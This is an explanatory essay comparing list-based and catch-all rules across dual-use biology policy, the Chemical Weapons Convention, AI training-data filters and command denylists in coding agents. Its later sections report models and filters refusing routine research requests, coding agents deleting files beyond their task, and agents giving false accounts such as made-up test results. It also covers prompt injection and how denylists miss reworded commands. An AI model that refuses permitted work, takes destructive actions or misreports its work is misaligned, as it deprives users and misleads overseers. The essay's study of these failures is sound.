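ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a US government web page, defines "dual use research of concern" as life sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. This could cover a lot of biology, but the 2012 policy applied only to what HHS, the US health department, calls a "well-defined subset" of it. A 2014 companion policy also required universities and other research institutions to review such work.

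The test had two parts:

1. Does the project involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, such as smallpox, Ebola or anthrax?
2. Could the project have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one?

The lists applied only "when combined", according to the University of North Texas' *Regulatory Background*, so research needed this review only if it used a listed agent in a listed type of experiment. Routine work with anthrax didn't need it, and neither did an experiment that made an unlisted virus more contagious.

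Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) recount in *Policy Case Study* that advisers first concentrated on the traits that research might give a pathogen, and that the government then limited its policies to those traits in the 15 agents. The limit made the rules much easier to apply, because predicting what an experiment will do to a virus takes expertise, and experts may disagree.

In 2017 the government added a framework, usually known as P3CO, for research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It covered research that was likely to enhance a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and it had no list of agents. It applied only to research with federal funding.

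### Horsepox

In 2016 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, told a World Health Organization committee that his laboratory had synthesised horsepox, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox. His team published the work in January 2018. Horsepox does not infect people, but critics feared that the published method would help someone recreate smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century.

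NTI's *Horsepox Research Accentuates Urgency for Global Action to Reduce Biological Risks* gives separate reasons why US dual-use rules did not apply to the horsepox project. The researchers worked in Canada, and their funding came from a private company, which Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* identifies as Tonix. Either fact alone put the project outside the rules. The rules would probably not have covered the same work in a federally funded American laboratory either, because horsepox was not one of the 15 agents on the US list. According to ContagionLive's *Mail Ordering Your Way to Horsepox*, the list left it out because it is no threat to humans.

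The policy therefore covered rebuilding smallpox but not rebuilding a close relative by a method that might also work for smallpox. Adding horsepox to the list would have closed that gap for later federally funded American projects, but it would not have affected Evans.

Other American rules might have caught the project. Berger and colleagues think that a university's biosafety committee would probably have reviewed it, and that a company selling synthetic DNA might have questioned the order because of its similarity to smallpox. But a biosafety committee mostly considers whether anyone in or near the laboratory could be infected, while Inglesby (2018) argues in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that the main danger was the published information.

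Canada already had broader oversight, which applied regardless of who funded the work, but the experiments still went ahead. Noyce and Evans, the two scientists who did them, write in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that they obtained a legal review and every institutional approval they needed, and that four federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. Inglesby quotes Evans as saying that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of regulating some of the steps.

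Noyce and Evans accept that this was dual-use research of concern, but defend it as a possible route to a safer smallpox vaccine and say that few people have the skills and facilities to repeat it. Berger and colleagues agree that few people have the skills, and add that horsepox is so similar to the virus in the original smallpox vaccine that the two may be equally safe to handle. Inglesby replies that the paper still made it easier to synthesise smallpox. He also points out that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it would have shared its own horsepox strain, so the researchers might not have needed to make the virus. Noyce and Evans wanted a synthetic version partly because it gave them "commercial freedom to operate", but this seems a weak reason to publish the method. An outside reviewer who asked about alternatives at the start might have found one.

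### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid of two strains of the coronavirus that causes Covid-19. The 2012 policy did not apply because no coronavirus was on its list. The dispute was about P3CO, which did not require a pathogen to be listed.

Boston University's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* gives two reasons for not telling the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a federal funder, about the experiments in advance. The university had paid for them itself, and it said they had involved no gain of function, meaning that they had not made the virus more dangerous. CBS News reported that Rutgers University professor Richard Ebright and other critics disputed the claim about gain of function.

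The funding was also not entirely clear. The paper's acknowledgments listed five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), of which NIAID is part. Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, wrote in a letter to NIH that the researchers should not have cited three of them, because the work neither arose from those grants nor fell within their scope. The other two had paid for shared equipment. The university also said that NIAID money had helped develop tools and platforms used in the research, but that such funding created no duty to report. The team's leader called the rules "a murky world" (Offord, *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*).

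According to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University’s COVID-19 research*, an NIAID official said the institute would have wanted to discuss the plans beforehand and could have sent them for special review if they met the definition. A member of the government's biosecurity advisory board told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that the work seemed to meet the criteria. Other scientists thought reviewers would have approved it. In Scientific American's *Which COVID Studies Pose a Biohazard?*, the virologist Jesse Bloom calls the experiments relatively low-risk because newer variants had already displaced both strains.

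| | Horsepox | Boston University coronavirus |
|---|---|---|
| On the 2012 list of agents? | No | No |
| In the United States? | No | Yes |
| Federally funded? | No | Disputed: university money, but some federally funded tools and equipment |
| Would P3CO have applied? | No; unclear even for a federally funded US project | Disputed |

A longer list of agents would not have settled either case. As far as anyone knows, neither project has hurt anybody, so we cannot calculate the list's coverage as we could for the drugs in Helsinki.

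### From a longer list to no list

The pandemic strengthened the case for wider rules. Critics of risky research noted that the coronavirus had killed only a tiny fraction of the people it infected, and concluded that oversight should cover more kinds of virus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023). Like the kitchen knives in the earlier example, a virus much less deadly than Ebola can do more total harm if it infects billions of people.

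The government replaced its policies in May 2024. According to NIH, the new policy extended dual-use review to all "select agents" (pathogens and toxins that federal law already controls), everything in the highest of four biological risk groups, and most of the group below. It put research on enhanced pandemic pathogens in a separate category. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the rules would cover more studies than before, but fewer than an earlier proposal would have. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long criticised the old guidance as too weak, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the policy was "a lot clearer and more specific" and gave it an A minus.

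The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but on May 5 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to revise or replace it. NIH's *Implementation Update*, issued two days later, stopped new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June NIH suspended existing projects that met the definition and ended support for some foreign ones, according to the University of Maine.

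The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. It describes the change as a move from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach. Its seven dangerous outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 test, but they now apply to any biological agent. The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

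Federal agencies may not fund research that meets this definition. Borderline projects go through several steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether a proposal meets, or could meet, the definition, and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If it could, the researcher and a committee at the institution weigh the risks and benefits and plan changes to keep the work out of the prohibited category.
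3. A single federal review board examines the proposal, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency.

The board may also audit up to 25% of the declarations in which researchers say their work does not meet the definition. It can choose these at random, but the policy doesn't require it to audit any.

The source of the money would matter less now in a case like Boston University's. Institutions with federal life sciences funding must check all their research against the definitions, including privately funded work, and each year report any that meets or might meet them to their main funding agency. The funding ban would still not apply. The definition would cover a case like horsepox because it includes rebuilding any extinct agent, but a privately funded Canadian laboratory with no US grants would still be outside the policy. The government has only promised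 to look at further ways of controlling private research.

As of late 2026 the policy was in force but not yet fully in operation. One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, still showed them as paused. The older law on select agents remains in force, so American researchers still have a list to check.

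### A treaty that bans chemicals by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on living processes. Any such chemical counts as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Lawyers call this catch-all clause the general purpose criterion.

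Water companies use chlorine to kill germs, and it is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. Its use as a weapon in the Syrian civil war was still illegal, because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. No one had to amend the treaty, and water companies could keep using chlorine.

The treaty also has three lists, called schedules:

- Schedule 1 contains chemicals with a history or high potential as weapons and few peaceful uses. The treaty limits how much a country may have and what it may use them for.
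- Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large quantities.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities but that could also serve as weapons or ingredients for them.

Countries must declare certain activities with these chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. Some large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals must also be declared and can be inspected, but the strictest routine checks apply to Schedule 1 chemicals.

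### Novichok before and after the listing

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, and the Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the programme in 1992. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished the treaty's lists that year without including the agents. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after contact with a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

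The OPCW's member countries agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. These were the first additions to the schedules since the treaty began.

| | Before June 2020 | Since June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Using Novichok, or making it for use, as a weapon | Banned | Banned |
| Declaring any Novichok weapons | Required | Required |
| Declaring laboratories that make it for permitted research | Not required under the Schedule 1 rules | Required above small amounts |
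| Routine inspection of those declared laboratories | No | Yes |
| Schedule 1 limits on quantities and transfers | No | Yes |

The Salisbury attack was therefore just as illegal in 2018 as it would be now, but the treaty had no routine way to check for unlisted nerve agents. A country could have made small amounts of one in a laboratory and called it defensive research, without having to declare the laboratory under the rules for listed agents. Any member could have requested a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, whether or not the chemical was listed, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

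Listing the agents earlier might not have prevented the attack, since a government that secretly keeps a banned weapon is unlikely to declare where it makes it. But it would have made an undeclared laboratory a violation without anyone having to prove what the laboratory was for. The delay was probably partly because listing a chemical means publishing its identity, which could help other people make it, a risk hospitals don't face when they list tranexamic acid.

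The new entries soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, two months after they took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was structurally similar to the newly listed ones but was not on the schedules, though the general ban still covered it.

### How far a catch-all clause should reach

The best argument for catch-all clauses is that nobody can list a danger they haven't thought of, and even known dangers can take years to reach a list. Wolinetz (2024) similarly testified to the US Senate that policy rarely moves as fast as science, so oversight needs to be flexible. Someone who wants to escape inspection can also use a list to see what to avoid, and so has a reason to choose a chemical just outside the schedules.

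It is hard to get different people to apply a broad clause in the same way. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits some chemicals for law enforcement, and its members disagreed for years about whether that covered such a gas. In 2021 they formally decided, over some countries' opposition, that spraying such chemicals into the air was inconsistent with law enforcement.

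The 2026 American policy leaves even more to judgment. Research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". One committee might read this as a one-in-ten chance and another as one in a thousand. Lipsitch wants stricter control of risky experiments and had liked the more specific 2024 rules. He said implementation of the new policy could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

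Vague rules can also stop useful work. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the US government paused 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which critics describe as slow to spread and treatable. Some of the paused work was on antibodies. The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

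Some of these pauses may have been justified. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and an experiment that made it resistant to more drugs could be very dangerous. But a researcher who fails to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years, so cautious researchers have a reason to drop a project or send it for review when in doubt. If many choose review, the federal board will have a lot of harmless proposals to read, and its members may tire of them as doctors tire of allergy alerts.

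A 2004 American law on smallpox caused similar worries. It made unauthorised work with the virus a crime, and defined the virus to include derivatives with more than 85% of its gene sequence. Berger and colleagues report that this alarmed scientists who studied other poxviruses, because most of those viruses are at least that similar to smallpox. The definition could therefore cover far more viruses than lawmakers intended.

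The chemical treaty burdens harmless work less because it exempts peaceful purposes, but copying that exemption into the research rules would defeat their aim. Evans wanted a vaccine and the Boston researchers were studying a virus that was already spreading, so a test based on purpose would presumably have cleared both. In biology the worry is often that a well-meaning scientist will have an accident or publish something that helps someone else do harm, and neither depends on the scientist's intent. The American policy therefore has to be based on effects, which are harder to predict.

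The agencies could make that question easier to answer by including in their guidance examples of pathogens and experiments that normally need review, and of others that normally don't, while keeping the general definition for everything else. A university with a tuberculosis project could then compare it with the examples, and a project like the horsepox one would not escape review just because nobody had named the virus.

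## Keyword filters for dual-use text in AI systems

A committee that oversees dual-use research can read each proposal. An AI developer may have hundreds of millions of documents to check before training a language model, and then a constant stream of requests from users. A keyword filter is a cheap way to sort them. It has four parts:

- a list of terms
- a matching rule, which defines what counts as a match (whether plurals do, for example)
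- a threshold, such as one match or two
- an action, such as removing the text, refusing the request or sending it on for a closer look

A newspaper could use a keyword filter to hold back any reader's comment that contains two or more words from a list of insults. The filter would let through a cruel comment in polite words but hold back a complaint that quoted someone else's insults.

### Precision and recall

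Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, so it equals one minus the false-negative rate. Suppose 200 of 100,000 texts are harmful, and a filter flags 180 of them along with 2% of the harmless ones:

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 1,996 | 97,804 | 99,800 |
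| All | 2,176 | 97,824 | 100,000 |

The filter has 90% recall but only 8% precision, because there are 499 harmless texts for every harmful one. If half of the texts were harmful, its precision would be 98%. A precision figure therefore means little unless we know how common harmful texts were in the test.

Suppose a classifier then examines the 2,176 flagged texts and correctly sorts 95% of the harmful texts and 95% of the harmless ones. It flags 171 harmful texts and about 100 harmless ones, which raises precision to 63% and lowers recall to 85.5%. A better classifier could raise recall to 90% at most, because the other 20 harmful texts never reach it.

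### The Deep Ignorance filter

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used this two-stage design to remove dual-use biology from a language model's training data. The researchers came from EleutherAI (a nonprofit AI research group), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They were concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Retraining can easily stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, but it is harder to add knowledge that the model never had.

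They did not work with truly dangerous text. Their target was a set of published papers that experts had chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for it, and "hazardous" below means text of that kind. The filter worked as follows:

1. Llama 3.3, a language model made by Meta, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the hazardous papers, then went through the terms again and kept those relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. This left 6,178.
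2. Software searched every training document for the terms. A document with fewer than two of them stayed in the training data without further review.
3. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, scored the documents with two or more terms. The researchers removed those that scored above a threshold.

The list escalated 8.42% of the 410 million web documents used for most of the training, and 9.36% of the 89 million documents in the final stage, which contained more scientific text. A keyword-only filter removes all of these. With the classifier added, the researchers removed 4.96% of the final-stage documents, just over half of those escalated. They had set the threshold low, at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. At a threshold of 0.5, the figure was 2.02%.

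O'Brien and colleagues then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. They measured hazardous knowledge with two versions of an exam. One presented four possible answers together, and the other had the model score each answer separately. Guessing would score about 25% on either version. They measured general knowledge by the average score on four standard tests.

| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Hazardous, answers together | Hazardous, answers separate | General knowledge |
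|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords only | Two stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two stages | Two stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two stages | Keywords only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters removed much of the hazardous knowledge, and on the second exam the models did about as well as guessing. The classifier made little difference to these results, although it let millions of escalated documents back in. It did help preserve general knowledge. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam, the model with keyword-only filtering throughout lost 1.7 percentage points, while the one with a classifier in the final stage lost 0.1. Part of this difference may be because the researchers replaced the documents removed from the final-stage data with ones the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science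 about the same.

The filtered models also had less hazardous knowledge than the unfiltered one after the researchers retrained them on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of hazardous text. But EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied to them. The filter limits what a model learns in training, so it gives less protection when the model can search the web.

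### What the list never escalated

More than 90% of the documents never reached the classifier, so it matters how many of them were hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues report that the list had a recall of 98% in a test on labelled documents, but that figure is less reassuring than it sounds.

Most of the test documents were scientific papers from the same collection as those used to build the list, or versions that a language model had rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. The other 7,664 were web documents that the list had already escalated, so it was bound to flag them again, and the published percentages imply that it flagged practically all of them. This is verification bias, as with the medical scans. The test shows that the list rarely misses papers like those used to build it, but not how often it misses hazardous web pages.

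Precision in the same test was 58% without the web documents and 44% with them. However, more than a third of the test documents were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web. Llama also labeled about 75,000 web documents that the list had escalated, and it classified only 11% as hazardous, despite instructions to count borderline cases.

If that 11% is typical, the list escalated about 3.9 million hazardous web documents. It let through about 375 million documents, so if 1% of those were hazardous, the list missed about as many as it found. A rate as high as 1% seems unlikely to me, but the study did not measure it. O'Brien and colleagues say they did not test their filters' accuracy on the real training data because labelling enough of it would be so difficult.

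As a partial check, Llama could feasibly have labelled another 75,000 documents, chosen at random from those the list had passed. If it found nothing hazardous, the rule of three would put the upper bound on hazardous documents the list missed at about 15,000 in 375 million, provided that Llama detects such text reliably.

The researchers infer that recall was high enough from how badly the filtered models did on the hazardous exam. This is good evidence, since a model that had read millions of hazardous documents would probably have learned something from them. However, the exam questions and the list came from the same collection of papers, so both might miss any kind of hazardous text that was absent from it.

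A developer can avoid the problem by running a classifier on every document. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their filter reduced a model's score on a hazardous exam from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its advantage over guessing, with no significant loss on general tests. Also flagging documents that mentioned items on a list of dangerous names gave no consistent improvement, probably because the classifier had already caught most of them. Neither study reports how many documents a classifier catches that a list misses.

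Chen and colleagues also warn that test results can mislead. A larger model was their best classifier on artificial test documents, but when they added it as a second filtering step, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous exam than one trained without filtering. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones.

### Harmless text that the filters removed

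Even with both stages, the Deep Ignorance filter removed a news report about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

This may be tolerable for training data, since a model can learn about basketball from other pages. EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is the more common worry, because removing nearly a tenth of the data had little effect on general tests. But its separate biology test left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with the hazardous material and where I expect the largest losses. Someone who wants help with vaccine research might notice a difference that the average score does not show.

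The amount of harmless text lost also depends on how strict the filter is. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) describes a keyword filter whose three levels removed 0.46%, 20.87% and 70.40% of a large collection of coronavirus papers. The strictest level probably removed many harmless papers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer method that removes individual tokens, so the rest of a document can stay.

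### Requests refused because of alarming words

When a filter wrongly blocks a request, a person goes without an answer. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer systems in an American competition. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of those containing words associated with attacks and 11.2% of the others. They also refused more often when students said they had permission (21.8% against 11.6%).

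The percentages in the first comparison imply that only about 120 of the requests contained the alarming words, and that these requests accounted for about 37 of the 291 refusals. Requests with those words were much more likely to be refused, but nearly nine in ten refusals happened without them. Campbell and colleagues found that a request's overall meaning predicted refusals far better than particular words did. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones, which is a problem for defenders, who have to discuss attacks to stop them. Some of the gap may also reflect what the students asked for rather than how they worded it.

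Newer models have similar trouble with biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that looked like ordinary research but contained a hidden hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones, so it did worse at telling them apart than a filter that refused at random.

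Most refusals came from the AI companies' separate filters, which blocked the request before the model could work on it. With GPT-5.5, a filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused only 4%. Systems that refused many routine tasks also refused many hazardous ones, which suggested to Wintermute and colleagues that both kinds of refusal depended on surface wording. Many of the routine tasks contained alarming language to make the test deliberately hard, so refusals should be rarer in everyday use. The researchers don't regard every routine task as perfectly safe.

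Models can still refuse everyday requests. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) recounts how a researcher asked several models in September 2026 to summarise the literature on a method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor and the open-weight models answered. An earlier Claude model had refused a question about the structure of DNA in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. These are one person's experiences, but they show why a researcher might switch to a model with fewer safeguards.

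### Classifiers that read whole conversations

A classifier can consider the context around an alarming word, but someone first has to define what it should look for. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that a broad category such as cyber abuse contains both harmful and legitimate requests, so its classifier learns from written rules for what to block and what to allow, such as journalism or defensive analysis. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives a model a written definition and the full conversation, then asks for separate verdicts on the user's intent and on the content. A harmful verdict on either is enough to flag the conversation.

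Training a classifier on the relevant subject seems to reduce false alarms. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a classifier built for biology blocked 1.0% of 300 harmless requests about proteins, compared with 11.3% for a general-purpose one. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high if hazardous requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is hazardous, and a classifier flags every hazardous request and 1% of harmless ones, only about one in a hundred flagged requests is hazardous.

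Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which supplied a list of warning signs, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. In a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, it detected 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. The published figures imply that roughly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were 400 in total, about 110 were harmless, and zero false positives in 110 prompts is compatible with an underlying false-positive rate of nearly 3%.

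The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real conversations. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations in which people were only discussing current events. Another system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. This review can correct false alarms, but it cannot catch harmful conversations that the classifier never flagged.

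## Command lists in AI coding agents

A filter on conversations limits what people can get an AI system to tell them. A coding agent also runs commands on a computer, often the user's own, so one bad command can destroy years of work. Most coding agents therefore check commands against lists of what to allow and what to stop. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of cases where these and other safeguards fell short. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run everything without asking.)

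### Deny, ask and allow

The language model in a coding agent can open a file only by writing a tool call. A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result, which the model uses to generate its next step. A session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times, and the agent usually has the same access to files as the user who started it.

Built-in tools do a fixed set of jobs, such as reading, editing and searching files. The shell tool runs any command a person could type into a terminal, for example to install software or test a program. When the agent uses a built-in tool, the harness opens the file itself, so it can identify exactly which file is involved. With a shell command, the harness has only a line of text, which another program carries out.

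Rules for shell commands usually lead to one of three decisions:

- Deny: the harness refuses the command.
- Ask: the harness shows the user a prompt and waits for an answer.
- Allow: the harness runs the command without asking.

The deny rules form a denylist, and the allow rules form an allowlist. If a command matches neither, the agent's usual default is to ask the user before running it.

Coding agents differ in how they handle a command that matches two rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, according to Anthropic's documentation. If a user denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service but allows one harmless command, Claude Code still refuses that command. OpenAI's Codex also applies the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. Google's Gemini CLI applies the matching rule with the highest priority number,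 according to Google's *Policy engine*, so an allow rule can override a deny rule.

The strictest setting for a command can mean different things in different tools. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes the rules for agents in VS Code, its code editor. Common read-only commands run automatically, and risky ones need approval. The strictest option is to mark a command as "false", which makes VS Code ask before running it but doesn't block it.

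Many harnesses can also run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and internet addresses a command can reach. OpenAI (2026) describes how the company combines sandboxing with command lists for its own staff. Codex works inside a sandbox, but rules let common harmless commands run outside it without approval. Other rules can block specific dangerous commands or send them to review.

### Rules match the text of a command

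A harmless example in OpenAI's documentation shows how literally these rules work. A rule makes Codex ask before it runs any command that begins with "gh pr view". The gh tool is used to work with GitHub, a website for sharing code, and this command displays a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project.

The rule matches "gh pr view 7888 --repo openai/codex", which displays pull request 7888 in OpenAI's Codex project. It doesn't match "gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888", which puts the words in a different order but displays the same page. The mismatch is harmless because both commands only display a page. But whoever wrote the rule presumably meant to cover viewing the page, and the rule covers only one way of requesting it.

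The same command can also have different effects. A command that runs a project's tests executes whatever is in the test files, and those files may have changed since the user last approved the command. A list of drug names has the same weakness, as the tranexamic acid mix-ups showed.

Agents often join several commands in one line, which makes matching harder. Claude Code, Codex and VS Code all try to split such a line and check each part, so that permission for one part doesn't extend to the rest. VS Code runs the line without user approval only if its rules allow every part. If Codex cannot safely split a line, it checks the whole line as a single command.

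Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" it names. Microsoft calls automatic approval of commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Both companies recommend a sandbox for firmer limits.

### Default rules in six products

Many users probably never write a rule, so the defaults matter. Zhong and colleagues compared six products, mostly as they stood in the spring of 2026:

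| Product | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox for shell commands | Built-in edits to project files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 150 | Off unless the user turns it on | Ask |
| VS Code Copilot | 122 | Off unless the user turns it on | Ask |
| Codex CLI | 120 | On, with a way out | Allow |
| Gemini CLI | 75 | Off unless the user turns it on | Ask |
| OpenCode | 10 | None | Allow |
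| Cursor | None | On, with a way out | Allow |

"With a way out" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside.

The number of rules is a poor measure of how strict a product is, because a rule can allow a command as well as forbid one. Cursor had no default rules but ran commands in a sandbox, while OpenCode had ten rules and no sandbox. A long list can also cover the wrong commands.

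Cursor has since changed its approach. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the recommended default since May 2026 is to run calls on the user's allowlist immediately, run other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and send the rest to a classifier.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from public GitHub issue trackers, and the rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

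The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. To develop more detailed categories, they first labelled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions. For most reports they saw the agent's labels first, so the review was "primed", as some double checks in hospitals are. The detailed counts are therefore probably less reliable than the totals.

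The researchers studied the damage in the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks, excluding unknown values from each percentage. Agents wrongly changed or overwrote files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent deleted years of teaching materials while reorganising folders, although the user had wanted to archive whatever didn't fit.

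Of the cases with known recoverability, 40% could not be fully recovered (23% were total losses and 17% partial). Another 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, for instance from backups, and 31% were easy to fix.

Where the reports showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, acknowledged the damage in 21%, and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. Someone who relies on an agent to report its own mistakes will therefore miss many of them, as hospitals do when they rely on voluntary reports.

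Zhong and colleagues then looked for causes in all 290 reports. A report could have several, so the counts overlap:

| Cause | Reports | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits of the harness** | **218** | **75%** |
| Shell commands escaped rules on built-in tools | 77 | 27% |
| Filters judged a command's text and not its effect | 52 | 18% |
| The sandbox was too strict or too loose | 41 | 14% |
| Fixed rules did not suit the task | 130 | 45% |
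| **Errors by the model** | **168** | **58%** |
| **Problems with user approval** | **105** | **36%** |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 | 28% |
| The prompt did not show what would happen | 31 | 11% |

The 77 reports in the second row involve a rule that worked as designed but covered only the built-in tools. In the 52 reports in the next row, the harness did check shell commands, but the text of a command did not reliably show what it would do. Some reports involve both problems. The three kinds of safeguard failure (rows two to four) appear in 147 reports, so these two kinds account for 106 to 129 reports, or 37% to 44% of the total.

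The figure of 218 could overstate the problem, because reports of weaknesses are often complaints about the harness itself. But even if all 83 weaknesses are among the 218, the other 135 are incidents or demonstrated attacks, so limits of the harness contributed to at least 65% of the 207 cases of those two kinds.

Many of the same cases also began with a mistake by the model. In 130 reports it did something the user had not intended, and in 56 it failed to follow explicit instructions. In 28 of those 56, the harness had dropped the instruction when it condensed a long session. A better model could still make this error because it would not see the instruction. Another 21 reports involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

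Strict rules can cause harm if they lead users to turn off protection. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In eighty reports, users had switched on automatic approval, which is tempting when a session would otherwise involve hundreds of prompts.

Incomplete denylists are also common outside these reports. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested 1,709 real denylists from GitHub. Depending on the kind of file operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists meant to block it did not fully block it.

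### Why the reports cannot give a rate

This evidence doesn't show how often coding agents cause damage. To calculate a rate, the researchers would need the total number of sessions or commands run during the same period. Coding agents have millions of users, but people generally don't report commands that work.

They would also need to know what share of the damage people report. The 158 incidents could come from a very rare problem that most victims report publicly, or from a common one that few do. People are probably more likely to write about losing a home folder than about a file they restored in ten seconds.

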